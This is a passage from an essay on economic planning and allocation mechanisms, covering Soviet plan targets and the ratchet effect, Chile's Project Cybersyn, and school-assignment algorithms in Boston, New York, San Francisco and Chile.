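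Gregory and Harrison found that enterprises' binding targets were usually in roubles, not the tonnages governments liked to announce, because most factories made too many different products to add up in any other way. Rouble targets rewarded high prices. A clothing factory that had to produce coats worth 1,000 roubles could make 100 at 10 roubles each or 80 at 12.50. Official prices were supposed to prevent this, but factories could exaggerate their costs or introduce a "new" model that had no official price yet. In 1934 the managers of an aircraft factory received a reprimand for poor-quality work and, days later, a reward for meeting the plan in roubles.

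Changing the proxy changed how factories could cheat. Until 1965 the main measure was gross output, which included unfinished goods, so a factory could meet its plan by piling up half-made products. The 1965 reform switched to sales. A 1979 resolution introduced a version of net output, whose advantages and disadvantages economists had debated throughout the 1970s. Kushnirsky recalls that the debate stopped once the party had made its choice, because the new measure officially had no shortcomings.

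Planners also had to decide how high to set each target. They seldom knew what a factory could produce, so they often set its target above the previous year's output. Russians called this planning from the achieved level. It gave managers a reason to hide capacity, a problem economists call the ratchet effect.

Suppose a factory can make 120 units a year, its first target is 100, and each later target is 3 per cent above the previous year's output. The manager gets a bonus whenever she meets the target. If she makes 120 in the first year, her next target is 123.6, and she never gets another bonus. If she makes exactly what the plan requires, she gets a bonus for seven years, until the target passes 120. The country loses about 74 units over those seven years, nearly 9 per cent of what the factory could have made. Meanwhile, her reports show steady growth and every target met.

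Enterprises hid their stocks of materials too. A minister of heavy industry once asked how his enterprises had met their production plans in full with half the supplies they had requested. An official replied that he had suspected they were using leftovers from the year before, but had found that they had met that year's plan too, with only 40 per cent of the supplies they had requested.

Planning from the achieved level did have the advantage of reducing disputes. In 1932 the vehicle industry, Gosplan and the Politburo's commission disagreed sharply about who should get vehicles. By the third quarter of 1933 their proposals were nearly identical, because everyone had come to treat the previous allocation as the starting point. But the first allocation had been close to random, so the agreement preserved its mistakes.

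### The search for one criterion

After Stalin's death, a group of mathematical economists hoped to replace these improvised targets with an optimal plan for the whole economy. Katsenelinboigen (1986), who took part, describes the effort in *Mathematical Economics in the Soviet Union*. The group's founding text was a book that Kantorovich wrote in 1942 but could not publish until 1959. It applied his method to the whole economy, which meant finding one criterion for everything the country produced.

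The economists disagreed about the criterion. V. V. Novozhilov proposed minimizing the total labour needed to produce a given list of final goods. This sounded Marxist, since Marx had traced value to labour. Somebody else had to supply the list, however. In the two-good economy, his method could find the way to make 40 A and 20 B with the least labour, but it could not determine whether those were the right amounts.

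Others, including Katsenelinboigen, wanted to maximise people's satisfaction. From the mid-1960s they worked out how to pursue this goal through a hierarchy. Each level would calculate prices for the level below, and an enterprise that maximised its profit at those prices would automatically serve the overall goal. Like McAllester's similar scheme, theirs did not specify how much each person should count.

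The theory also assumed that enterprises would report their capacity truthfully and try to exceed their targets, but the ratchet gave them good reason to do neither. Katsenelinboigen says the group came to see this assumption as a mistake in the 1970s. Researchers around A. Ya. Lerner tried to design incentives for honest reporting, but Lerner lost his job after he asked to emigrate to Israel, and the work made little further progress.

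Gosplan was hostile to mathematical economics, but pressure from above forced it to show some interest. It opened a department for mathematical methods in the early 1960s and demoted it to a subdepartment about ten years later. Kushnirsky, who built economic models for planners, thinks the planners had practical reasons for their scepticism. They knew how to justify a set of targets, but nobody could tell them how to make enterprises carry out an optimal plan.

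The new methods also required information in an unfamiliar order. An input-output table, which records how much each industry uses of every other industry's product, lets a planner start from the final goods people should have and calculate the output required. Gosplan instead estimated what industry could produce and derived from that how much demand to satisfy. Its staff found final demand harder to determine than output, and their usual procedure let them avoid stating it in advance.

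Computers spread through Gosplan from the late 1960s, but planners used them mostly to speed up existing routines. The official organising the new system estimated that 90 per cent of the calculations for annual plans needed only straightforward data processing. Kushnirsky's team once mapped the Ukrainian planning process as a network of more than 5,000 operations, so that managers could see which delays mattered. The process gradually fell behind schedule. Kushnirsky received a certificate confirming that the experiment had succeeded, but Ukraine's planners never used the method again.

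Politics helps to explain both the early support and the later disappointment. Many Soviet leaders liked mathematical planning because it promised efficiency without markets, which would have reduced their power. Reformers who wanted markets dismissed it as an attempt to build a "golden cage". Kantorovich had expected his ideas to win over most economists within five to seven years. Katsenelinboigen guessed it would take two generations, and later decided his own guess was too optimistic.

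### Who could object

Managers who thought a target was wrong could petition their superiors to change it. Each annual or quarterly plan brought thousands of petitions. Markevich and Gregory describe one from 1935, when timber producers in the Gorky region considered their target of 25 million cubic metres unrealistic. They went to local party and state officials, who telegraphed Gosplan to ask for 23 million, citing a lack of horses and the difficulty of floating logs downriver. Molotov convened a commission that included the chairman of Gosplan and the minister for timber. The commission kept the target but gave the region 50 more tractors.

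This was an appeal, since the petitioner asked for a review of one decision and did not challenge the plan's priorities. Few petitioners got such a thorough hearing. It took several of the country's most senior officials to settle a dispute over less than 1 per cent of national timber output.

Powerful patrons made a great difference. The railways received too little investment until Lazar Kaganovich, a close associate of Stalin's, became transport minister in 1935. Within a year he had obtained more money despite Gosplan's opposition. During the famine, Stalin lowered grain quotas for some regions after their party leaders appealed to him. Gregory and Harrison write that Ukraine's party leader, unlike others, did not fight for a lower quota, and that millions died there as a result. They also blame bad weather and planning errors for the famine, but peasants' chances of relief depended partly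 on officials they had not chosen.

A customer could complain about a supplier to the state arbitration commission, but it risked angering a firm it would need again. One supplier warned that it would remember a refusal to pay its illegal price when the next order came. Many managers relied instead on fixers, known in Russian as *tolkachi* ("pushers"), who used personal contacts to obtain supplies. Stalin eventually banned enterprises from keeping agents in Moscow, but unofficial deals continued, some by barter, and one was paid for with a suitcase full of cigarettes.

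Superiors mostly tolerated the deals because plans could not have worked without them. But managers could use their contacts only to get what their factories needed, which sometimes left less for consumers. Research on the period after Stalin found that firms diverted goods meant for the shops into production.

Ordinary people wrote letters of complaint, which the Politburo monitored for signs of discontent among workers. The secret police supplemented these with informers' reports and the graffiti on factory walls. A flood of letters could warn the leaders that consumption was getting dangerously low. In the surplus model, the letters helped Stalin locate his constraint but gave the writers no influence over his objective.

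Challenging the objective itself was dangerous. In 1929 Stalin purged Gosplan of specialists who argued for realistic plans. One planner joked that his colleagues would rather stand up for high growth rates than sit in jail for low ones. In 1947 Nikolai Voznesensky, then Gosplan's chairman, persuaded Stalin to raise an investment limit from 40 to 50 billion roubles, and the final figure was 55 billion. Stalin praised him for disagreeing openly, but had him shot after rivals turned Stalin against him.

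Criticism was less risky by the 1970s, but it stayed mostly private. Economists could sometimes send a memo to the Central Committee, which Kushnirsky describes as a privilege. A censor once told him not to publish economic forecasts while the leadership was considering the next five-year plan, but later allowed them as long as they did not contradict the approved figures.

### Why planning failed, and what better AI would leave untouched

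Difficulties with computation explain some of the failures. Planners could not carry every correction through all the balances, so they issued plans that did not add up. Present-day computers could do that arithmetic easily. But faster calculation would not have produced a final plan in the 1930s, because superiors kept changing the targets. Slow calculation also harmed some industries less than others. The Soviet Union built nuclear and aerospace industries after the war, when its leaders gave them money and attention.

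Planners' lack of knowledge was at least as serious a problem. A supply official in the 1930s said that his office would give 100 units to one branch and 90 to another, then reverse the amounts the next quarter and see what happened. An AI planner could learn much better norms from records of what factories used and made. Sensors might also reveal some of the capacity that managers hid.

However, ministries deliberately caused much of this ignorance. They withheld figures from Gosplan on grounds of national security, and proposed modest targets to it while quietly setting tougher ones for their own enterprises. Better AI would make some lies easier to catch, but it would not remove the reasons for lying and could even strengthen them. A system that estimated each factory's capacity from its best past results would apply the ratchet more precisely than any Gosplan official. A manager who understood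 this would run her machines slowly whenever the sensors were on, to keep her future targets low.

Giving enterprises more freedom did not solve the problem by itself. At the end of 1932 Sergo Ordzhonikidze, the minister of heavy industry, cancelled the central plans for supplying equipment to the iron, steel, coal and oil industries and told buyers and sellers to make their own arrangements. Buyers had little reason to economise and placed hugely inflated orders. Suppliers had no instructions for rationing their goods and could face prosecution for refusing an order. The following spring, the Politburo had the most radical reformers dismissed.

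Dictatorship made all of this worse. It allowed Stalin to choose an objective that treated people's consumption as a cost, and to silence those who objected. But dictatorship cannot be the whole explanation, because Kushnirsky describes much the same padding and concealment in the 1970s, under far less violent leaders. The Soviet record cannot show how much would have changed under a government that voters could remove, since no Soviet planner worked for one.

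Better AI would not make such a government more likely, and it might make a dictator more effective. The length of his working day limited Stalin's power in practice. He spent about 1,700 hours in meetings in 1934, and the year before he had complained that paperwork was piling up to his chest. An AI system that read every petition and drafted every reply would let a ruler intervene in far more decisions than Stalin could.

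It would also leave the problem of commitment unsolved. The ratchet would no longer lead managers to hold back if they could trust a promise that good results would not raise next year's target. Stalin refused to bind himself by any rules, and his subordinates behaved accordingly. Managers would have no more reason to trust an AI planner if the people in charge of it could change its targets at will.

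## Getting signals back from the people affected: Chile's Project Cybersyn

In the early 1970s, Chile's elected government tried to coordinate much of the country's industry from the capital. Salvador Allende, a socialist, narrowly won the presidency in 1970 and promised to bring the main industries under state control while keeping elections and a free press. By the end of 1971, the state had taken over more than 150 enterprises, including 12 of the country's 20 largest. CORFO, the state development agency that had to manage them, had no experience of anything similar. The governing parties divided the factory manager ("interventor") posts equally among themselves. Some interventors were unqualified or corrupt, and workers sometimes refused to listen to a manager from a rival party.

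In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer near the top of CORFO, wrote to the British consultant Stafford Beer for advice. Beer applied cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, to managing firms. Their collaboration became Project Cybersyn, a system meant to warn the government quickly of problems in a factory, but only after giving the factory a chance to fix them. As the historian Eden Medina (2013) recounts in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*, President Allende insisted that it be "decentralising, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic". When Beer showed him a diagram and reached the top box, which he had reserved for the president, Allende said, "At last, *el pueblo*" (the people).

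Cybersyn helped human planners but did not itself calculate who should get what. The government had already chosen the objective, which *Rethinking algorithmic regulation* (Medina, 2015) identifies as higher industrial production.

### What the team built

| Part | Purpose | How far it got by September 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernet | Carry figures and messages by telex | In regular use |
| Cyberstride | Flag unusual production figures | Running, but with long delays |
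| CHECO | Simulate the effects of economic policies | Experiments only |
| Operations room | Display problems to decision-makers | Prototype, never in regular use |
| Cyberfolk | Collect citizens' reactions to broadcasts | A handful of prototype meters |

Telex machines send typed text over a communications network. The previous government had bought 400 of them and left them in storage, so the team could start without importing any. Computers were scarcer, and the project got time on only one mainframe. It started on an IBM machine but moved to a less busy one when processing delays exceeded 48 hours. By May 1973 the team had brought 26.7 per cent of the nationalised enterprises, more than 100 in all, into the system to some degree. These enterprises earned half of the sector's revenue.

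The operations room, with its seven white chairs and buttons in the armrests, became the project's best-known image. According to Medina, its screens showed slides from projectors behind the wall, where an assistant also changed the labels on the alert panels by hand. When Allende tried the buttons on the last day of 1972, the wrong slides appeared because the summer heat had made the electronics malfunction.

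The simulator gave poor results when the team tested it on national statistics, and Beer blamed the age of the figures. In *Project Cybersyn* (2022), his notes on Medina's book, Cosma Shalizi observes that Medina never mentions a decision-maker consulting the simulator.

### How a factory's figure was supposed to travel

Engineers visited each factory, drew a flowchart of its work and chose about five figures to track, such as raw materials used, energy consumed or the share of workers absent. They also set a normal range for each figure. The factory then sent its figures to Santiago once a day, and the Cyberstride software discarded those that looked normal.

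Cyberstride also used a statistical method to estimate whether a change was a one-off, a lasting shift or the start of a trend, and revised its forecasts as new figures came in. Suppose absence at a textile mill is usually 5 per cent and one day reaches 9. If the next figure is 5, a one-off becomes more likely. A second 9 would suggest a lasting rise, and 13 would suggest a trend.

Beer called an alert an algedonic signal, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. It was supposed to go only to the interventor at first. If he did not solve the problem within a set time, the team would tell the CORFO committee for his industry. Problems the committee could not solve would go to CORFO's general management, then to a meeting in the operations room, and finally to CORFO's most senior officials.

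This design came from Beer's viable system model, which he based on the human nervous system. The model has five levels. Individual plants make up the first, the second carries information between them, and the third directs daily operations. The fourth plans for the future, and the fifth sets the overall direction. Beer thought the same structure recurred at every scale, with plants nested in enterprises, enterprises in industries, and industries in the nation. Each part would run its own affairs unless it threatened the stability of the whole. But if the needs of two parts conflicted, only the top could decide which should give way.

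The engineers set the time limit separately for each enterprise, a task Beer called "designing freedom". Suppose a spinning mill has five days to deal with a fall in output. If it recovers on the fourth day, nobody above the mill needs to know. A limit of ten days would give the manager more freedom, but the weavers who depend on the mill might run out of yarn. A planner who sets the limit therefore also decides how much the weavers' losses count against the mill's freedom.

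Delays would have used up some of that time. Raúl Espejo, one of the project's directors, recalls in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (2022) that data and reports took a few days to arrive, which the team called "almost real time". If an alert took three days to reach the spinning mill, a five-day limit counted from the first bad figure would leave only two days to act. The manager would usually have noticed a broken machine before the alert arrived. Alerts could have helped him more with slow changes that nobody at the mill had noticed.

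### How alerts travelled in practice

The waiting period does not seem to have worked as designed. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office ran the factories' figures through the computer each afternoon and sent the results to CORFO's telex room without notifying the interventors. Shalizi quotes a different account from Medina's book, in which the staff alerted the enterprise, the telex room and Espejo at the same time. The accounts differ on whether the staff told the factory, but in both, CORFO found out immediately.

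The factory's freedom therefore depended on officials ignoring information they already had. As with Soviet managers and their targets, a promise from above gave little protection if officials could break it whenever they liked. The factory would have been better protected if the software had run on site and sent nothing to CORFO until the time limit expired. Chile could not do this because it had only one mainframe for the project. Shalizi points out that the program would now run easily on a phone, so a planner would no longer need to collect every figure immediately.

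Cybersyn also depended on honest reporting. If the mill's normal range started at 9,000 metres of cloth a day, a manager who had made 8,200 could avoid an alert by reporting 9,000. Shalizi notes that Medina never mentions this problem, and suggests that it would have mattered if Cybersyn had become important. The former interventor of MADEMSA, a maker of electrical appliances, said employees there were already using the indicators as a basis for bonuses. He thought the figures motivated people to work for collective output, but the bonuses would also have given them a reason to improve the figures without improving the work.

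### Who chose the indicators

Beer wanted workers to control the system, and argued that nobody was better qualified to model a plant than someone who spent his life working in it. In practice, engineers built the models. They were supposed to work with committees of workers, but Medina found that they often talked down to the workers or dealt only with management. Most workers did not know that Cybersyn existed. The team drew up training programmes for them, but events cut these short.

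Espejo remembers it differently. He writes that engineers agreed on the indicators with both managers and workers. Practice probably varied between plants, and Espejo is describing work he helped to direct. A letter from an engineer on the team, who modelled textile factories, supports Medina's account. He complained that he had not seen a single manager motivated by the project's central idea, and feared that the result would be more bureaucracy.

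The choice of indicators affected what workers could communicate. Cyberstride measured "social unease" as the share of employees absent that day. This is a crude proxy, because absence might rise with flu or a bus breakdown, and people who were furious about their pay might still come to work every day. A committee of workers might have asked for a count of injuries or unresolved complaints instead. That would have given its members a say in how the factory was monitored, but not in whether higher production should be the goal.

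The design also favoured some workers over others. Beer replaced keyboards with large buttons so that men who could not type could use the operations room without a female typist. He wanted factory workers to be able to use the room, but Medina observes that the design reflected an idea of a worker that excluded clerical workers.

She also sees a risk in Beer's more radical proposal that workers build the models themselves. If workers had put their knowledge into software, a later government could have used it to run the factory without consulting them.

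### A dial in the living room

In March 1972 Beer proposed Project Cyberfolk, a way for citizens to respond to the government directly. It would have put algedonic meters in a representative sample of homes. Evgeny Morozov, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Project Cyberfolk*, describes a dial that people could turn anywhere from extreme unhappiness to complete bliss. The meters would have sent the readings over the television networks during political broadcasts. Beer hoped that a government with such quick feedback would respond to public demands instead of repressing dissent.

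A sudden drop in the readings would have been a useful warning. A representative sample would also have included people who never write to a minister or attend a meeting. But a total or an average can hide a serious conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 metered homes are in the north of the two-good economy, 40 are in the south, and every dial stands at 50. A minister announces that the country will switch from 40 A and 20 B to 50 A and no B. The northerners turn their dials up to 70 and the southerners turn theirs down to 20. The average is still 50, although the south is about to lose everything.

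Officials could see the conflict by looking at each region separately, but they could not learn from the readings how much weight to give each side. Nor could they be sure what had upset the southerners. A person might turn down the dial because of the plan, the minister's manner or that morning's bread queue, and she would have no way to propose an alternative. She could also exaggerate, as in a survey. If the government treated the average as its objective, it could raise the score by making more pleasing speeches.

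The government would also have decided which policies to discuss on television. Southerners could have reacted to the switch once the minister announced it, but they could not have used the dial to get the weights discussed.

### The October 1972 strike

In October 1972 an association of some 40,000 truck drivers went on strike to stop the state from setting up a rival trucking company. Shopkeepers, bank clerks and professional associations joined. The strike threatened the distribution of food and fuel, and Medina writes in *Project Cybersyn* that it was also meant to create the conditions for a coup.

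Flores set up an emergency centre and extended the telex network beyond industry. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Officials used the messages to find out which roads were open, track trucks, and direct fuel and materials to where people most needed them. A CORFO energy official later credited the network with coordinating 200 trucks whose drivers were loyal to the government.

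These figures come from participants, but the government almost certainly used the network heavily and found it useful. It is much less clear how many deliveries depended on it. Shalizi argues that telegrams would have worked as well, and that the network's main advantage over the telephone was an automatic written record. The messages do not appear to have involved Cyberstride, and the operations room was not finished until late December.

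Unlike Cyberstride's indicators, the telex let senders report problems that engineers hadn't chosen to track in advance, such as a blocked bridge or a town that had run out of diesel.

The October strike ended in a political compromise, in which Allende brought senior military officers into his cabinet. Cybersyn's network probably gave him more time and a better bargaining position. Some admirers credit Cybersyn with more. New Socialist, for example, writes that it enabled the government to overcome the October strike and gave it the means to defeat a second one in 1973. During the second strike, the network again helped officials find trucks and open roads, but it could not protect drivers from attack. By mid-August, 20 people had died.

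New Socialist also reports that in the second strike the government maintained 50 to 70 per cent of food supplies with only 10 to 30 per cent of the trucks. Even if these figures are right, they don't show how much the telexes helped, because drivers may also have worked longer hours or officials may have given food priority over other cargo.

The strike was itself a signal that the strikers objected to the government's plans for their industry. The telex network helped officials work around the strike, but changing those plans required political negotiation.

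The network left the government better informed. After October, CORFO staff compiled a daily report on production, transport and shortages from data a few days old. Officials had previously waited about six months for economic statistics.

### A tool of central control?

Chilean opposition magazines described Cybersyn as surveillance. In early 1973 *Ercilla* ran an article headlined "Mr. Beer's 'Big Brother'", and *Qué Pasa* said that the government was controlling Chileans by computer. Abroad, *New Scientist* and *Science for People* published criticism that the system was too centralised. The American computing expert Herb Grosch did not believe that Beer's team could have built it so quickly, and called the whole concept "beastly".

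The critics were right that information flowed to the centre and that the safeguards were weak. But they overestimated what Cybersyn could do. It tracked about five numbers per factory in a minority of nationalised enterprises, and its alerts flagged problems without showing how to solve them. The system was never finished. Shalizi compares what it would have been to a modern dashboard and thinks calling it decentralised planning is nonsense.

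Beer feared that officials would adopt parts of his design and end up with "an old system of government with some new tools". Some members of the opposition wrote to congratulate him on everything except worker participation, and the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems. Uruguay later used Cyberstride's forecasting method in its president's office. Espejo was impressed by the system there, but regretted that it had become an information system and not a way to balance power between the government and companies. He regards Beer's model as Cybersyn's main contribution and thinks many critics missed this because they concentrated on the technology.

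Medina reads Cybersyn as a product of Allende's politics. Both Beer and Allende wanted to extend central coordination while preserving freedom at lower levels, and both accepted that the welfare of the whole would sometimes come first. Medina credits the team with trying to build political values into a machine, but finds that the project mostly reinforced existing relations between managers, experts and workers. Her account seems fairer than the legend of a "socialist internet", which Vehlken (2022) lists among many admiring headlines.

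### What the coup prevented anyone from learning

On 11 September 1973, less than 18 months after Cyberstride produced its first results, the armed forces overthrew the government, and Allende died in the presidential palace. Soldiers tried to understand the operations room and then dismantled it.

The coup is not evidence that Cybersyn failed. Allende faced a hostile United States, runaway inflation and violent opposition, which could have brought down his government however well it monitored its factories. Flores had come to doubt that the system could deal with problems such as hoarding and the lack of foreign credit. A few more years might not have made it work, because the delays, the bypassed waiting period and the neglect of workers all came before the coup and would have needed solutions under any government.

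Comparing enterprises in the system with those outside it would not settle the matter either. The 26.7 per cent that had joined earned half of the revenue, so on average each earned about 2.7 times as much as one that had not. Taking part also depended on the manager. MADEMSA stopped work on Cybersyn when its interventor left. If the connected enterprises had performed better, the reason might only have been that they were larger or had keener managers.

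A better test would have been to connect similar factories to the network in random order and check their output independently for several years. Testing Beer's claim about autonomy would also have required giving some factories a waiting period that CORFO could not bypass.

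## Letting people state preferences safely: school places

A Chilean factory manager could avoid an alert by misreporting his output, and a citizen with one of Beer's dials could have exaggerated her displeasure. School authorities have found a way to remove the incentive to misreport when families state which schools they prefer. Many let families rank schools, and a program then assigns the places. The procedure the program follows determines whether families can safely give their real ranking.

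### Two ways to place three pupils

Suppose pupils a, b and c are applying to schools X, Y and Z, which have one place each. Pupils a and b prefer X, then Y, then Z. Pupil c prefers Y, then X, then Z. Each school has a priority rule that ranks applicants when there are more of them than places. X puts a first, and Y puts b ahead of c.

Under immediate acceptance, schools fill their places with first choices before they consider second choices, and every acceptance is final. In the first round, a and b apply to X, which takes a, while c applies to Y and gets in as its only applicant. In the second round, b applies to Y, but it is already full, so she ends up at Z even though she has a better claim to the place at Y than c. If she had lied and ranked Y first, Y would have compared her with c in the first round and taken her.

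Under deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962, every acceptance is provisional until the end. School X holds student a's application and rejects student b's, while school Y holds student c's. Student b then applies to Y, which prefers her to c and so rejects c. Student c then applies to X, is rejected in favor of a, and goes to school Z.

| Procedure | b's list | a | b | c |
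|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate acceptance | Honest | X | Z | Y |
| Immediate acceptance | Y first | X | Y | Z |
| Deferred acceptance | Honest | X | Y | Z |

A procedure is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misstating their preferences, whatever everyone else does. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for pupils because trying for a popular school doesn't hurt their chances at other schools. Pupil b applies to Y a round late, but she has the same priority there as if she had ranked it first. Pupil c can't gain by lying either, because a has priority over her at X and b has priority over her at Y. People who answer surveys or paired comparisons have no assurance that misstating their preferences won't help them.

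The guarantee fails if the district limits the length of the list. If b could name only one school, she would have to guess whether X was worth the risk. The guarantee also fails if a school gives priority to pupils who rank it first.

Deferred acceptance can also leave pupils wanting to swap. Suppose d prefers Y but has top priority at X, while e prefers X but has top priority at Y. A third pupil, f, also wants X, where she has lower priority than d but higher priority than e. Her application pushes e out of X, e then pushes d out of Y, and d pushes f out of X. So d and e each get their second choice, and f goes to Z anyway.

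Another strategy-proof procedure, top trading cycles, would let d and e trade their priorities so that both get their first choice. But f could then complain that e had taken a place for which f had higher priority. Choosing between the two procedures therefore means deciding whether a priority is a right that other pupils must respect or an asset its holder can trade.

### Evidence from Boston and New York

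Boston used immediate acceptance until 2005, and in its school guide it advised parents who wanted a better chance of their first choice to "consider choosing less popular schools". One parents' group recommended ranking a popular school first and a "safe" one second. Ranking popular schools both first and second was a mistake whatever a family wanted, because a school with more first-choice applicants than places had none left for anyone who ranked it second.

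Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) counted how many families made this mistake in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*. Of 15,135 pupils, 2,910 listed two such schools at the top, and 782 of those ended up without a place. Sixty-three of the 782 would have got a school on their list if they had left out the second popular one.

That is only about one pupil in 240, but the figure counts a single kind of mistake, one the researchers could detect without knowing what families really wanted. It leaves out every family that gave up on its favourite school as a precaution and might have got in. The evidence also showed that some parents knew how to rank schools strategically and others did not, and this unfairness helped to persuade the city to change the system. In July 2005 the Boston School Committee voted to adopt deferred acceptance. The figures make a good case for the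 change, though they do not measure how much better pupils did afterwards.

New York changed its high school admissions for the class entering in 2004, mainly because the old system left many pupils without an offer from any school they had listed. Pupils could list five programmes out of more than 500, and each school made its own offers. About 17,000 pupils received several offers while tens of thousands received none, and about 30,000 ended up at a school they had not listed. That number fell to about 3,000 in the first year of deferred acceptance, according to Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth in *The New York City High School Match*.

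Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to letting pupils list 12 programmes instead of five and giving each pupil a single offer; honest ranking was not the main cause. The new system also wasn't fully strategy-proof, because more than 22,000 pupils used all 12 lines and may have had to leave out schools they wanted. The city has since removed the limit.

A later study, *The Welfare Effects of Coordinated Assignment* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Agarwal and Pathak, 2017), estimated pupils' preferences from their applications. According to the study, the new procedure achieved 80 per cent of the possible gain over sending everyone to a neighbourhood school. That figure depends on adding up the gains of different pupils.

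### The priority rule decides who gains

In the three-pupil example, b gets Y only because Y's rule puts her ahead of c. Suppose b lives nearer to Y and has higher test scores, while c has a sister at Y and comes from a poorer family. Both rank the schools honestly.

| Priority rule at Y | Who gets Y | Who goes to Z |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | b | c |
| Test scores | b | c |
| Siblings | c | b |
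| Disadvantage | c | b |

Deferred acceptance works equally well with any of these priority rules and provides no reason to choose one over another. In Boston the central administration set the priorities, and it favoured children who lived within walking distance for half the places at most schools. *Overlapping Reserves without a Common Priority* (2026) describes Chile's national order, which puts siblings first, then disadvantaged pupils up to a target of 15 per cent, then children of school employees, and then former pupils.

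Such broad categories leave many ties, which districts usually break by lottery. Officials also have to decide how the lottery works. New York gives each pupil one number that counts at every school, whereas Chile has used a separate number for each application. Mukhopadhyay, Strasser Ceballos and colleagues (2026), in *Rules, Choice, and Chance*, simulated the effects. In New York, 72 per cent of the luckiest tenth of pupils got their first choice and 1.5 per cent got no place. In the unluckiest tenth, 13 per cent got their first choice and 44 per cent got no place.

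In Chile, the luckiest tenth of pupils were 16 percentage points more likely to get their first choice than the unluckiest tenth, compared with 58.5 points in New York, although the two figures use different measures of luck. Giving each Chilean pupil a single lottery number for all schools would have raised the share getting their first choice slightly, from 53.9 to 56.1 per cent, but left 0.4 percentage points more without any place. A pupil with a bad number would also have had it at every school. The New York results are less certain because they use artificial lists that match published totals, while the Chilean results use families' real lists.

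### Boston's start times

Boston's most heated dispute over an algorithm was about when the school day should start. The same buses can serve several schools if the schools start at different times. Three schools that all start at 8.15 need three sets of buses, but one set can serve them all if they start at 7.15, 8.15 and 9.15, which means one school has to accept the earliest start.

In 2017 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote a program to choose school start times for the whole district. Officials wanted to save money on buses, let teenagers start later and avoid late finishes for young children. That December the district announced new times for most of its schools. Some primary schools would have started at 7.15 and finished in the early afternoon, so many parents would have had to rearrange their work or pay for childcare. They protested, and the district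 withdrew the plan within weeks, before it took effect.

The parents objected to the rule and to the way they learned of it. The officials' aims had sounded reasonable, but families could not tell how they would be affected until the program had chosen a time for each school, and by then the district was presenting a finished timetable. The district could have published several timetables that weighted savings, sleep and disruption differently, so that parents could see what they were choosing between. Supporters of the plan pointed out that the old timetable had favoured whiter and richer neighbourhoods, and withdrawing the plan left that advantage in place.

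### San Francisco gives up on citywide choice

San Francisco adopted its present assignment system in 2011. Families can apply to any public school in the city, and a version of top trading cycles assigns the places. Elementary schools give priority to siblings and then to children from neighbourhoods where test scores are lowest. The main aim was to reduce segregation, but segregation had increased by 2018, and the Board of Education voted to replace the system.

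Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, examined why a strategy-proof procedure with a priority for disadvantaged children had failed. They used 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017, along with interviews and online discussions. The priority worked as its designers intended, and 96 per cent of eligible children got their first choice, compared with 58 per cent of the others. But on average, eligible children enrolled in schools where 45 per cent of third-graders met the state's English standard, while other children enrolled in schools where 57 per cent did.

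Priority at a sought-after school helps only children who apply there. One mother without a car said she could not take a kindergartner with special needs up a steep hill in the rain. Other families may have preferred a school near home or one where their child would not be in a small minority. The program cannot distinguish these reasons because it receives only a ranking with the local school first.

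None of the 13 parents Robertson and colleagues interviewed felt they clearly understood the algorithm. One said it "could be bingo in the background for all I know". Another had heard from some parents that she should list as many schools as possible, and from others that she should list only two. Under a strategy-proof procedure, leaving out schools she wanted could never have helped her. But that guarantee spares families from strategizing only if they know about it and believe it. Most of the 13 parents had degrees, so the interviews are weak evidence about the families the priority was meant to help.

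In 2020 the board approved a plan to divide the city into zones, but the pandemic, administrative problems and budget deficits delayed it, and it never started. Meanwhile the existing system became more predictable. In March 2026 the school district reported that 96 per cent of children entering kindergarten, sixth or ninth grade received one of their choices, up from 85 per cent in 2018 (SFUSD, 2026). Sixty-nine per cent received their first choice.

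Despite these results, the board voted 5–2 on 13 October 2026 to replace the system with a plan that guarantees every child a place at an elementary school near home. Under the plan, families can apply elsewhere only for citywide programmes, such as language immersion. The board passed over an alternative that would have guaranteed a local place to families who applied on time and let them apply to other schools too. Maxwell (2026) reports in *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice* that 72 per cent of nearly 3,000 respondents to a district survey had said the alternative would meet their needs, compared with 48 per cent for the plan the board chose.

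Some board members argued for overriding the survey because open choice favours families with the time to research schools, and the schools those families avoid then lose pupils and resources. A parent asked whether a plan meets her own needs has no reason to count that loss. But some of the parents who objected lived in the southeast of the city, where the neglected schools are concentrated. They feared that the plan would take away their option of sending their children elsewhere before anyone had improved the schools nearby.

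The district's analysis suggests why one rule could please some neighbourhoods and alarm others. SFUSD's *Study Session 1 Recap* (2026) reports that most families in parts of the west already rank their local school first, while very few do in parts of the east and southeast. District staff also concluded that assignment rules alone do little to change diversity.

Families also objected to the consultation. SFUSD's *Community Engagement* records that earlier in the redesign, many African American and Latinx families told the district they distrusted its motives. In 2026 the head of Coleman Advocates, a group that campaigns for the city's children, asked the board to hold town halls instead of relying on a survey. Boehm (2026) found in *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery* that many parents who dislike the lottery expect to hate its successor more.

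The October vote only set a direction, and the district still has to draw the boundaries that will determine each address's local school. According to SFUSD (2026), the board will hold its final vote on 13 April 2027, and the new system will start with children who enrol in 2028–29. The boundaries will in effect be a priority rule, so many families cannot tell whether they gain or lose until they see the map.

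### Chile argues over merit and chance

Chile's national admission system grew out of a 2015 law that aimed to reduce segregation between schools. Families rank publicly funded schools on a single website, and the government uses deferred acceptance to assign places. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Sistema de Admisión Escolar (SAE)* (2025) reported that, for the 2026 school year, 52.5 per cent of applicants got their first preference and 92.8 per cent got a place at some school.

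Critics call the system the *tómbola*, or raffle. They mainly complain that admission to popular schools depends too much on luck and not at all on effort. Libertad y Desarrollo's *Modificaciones al SAE* (2026), a paper from a free-market think tank, argues that the system has disregarded pupils' abilities and academic merit. This is a dispute about the priority rule. Defenders of the lottery can answer that a young child's marks partly reflect her parents' education and income, so selection by marks could restore the segregation the law was meant to reduce.

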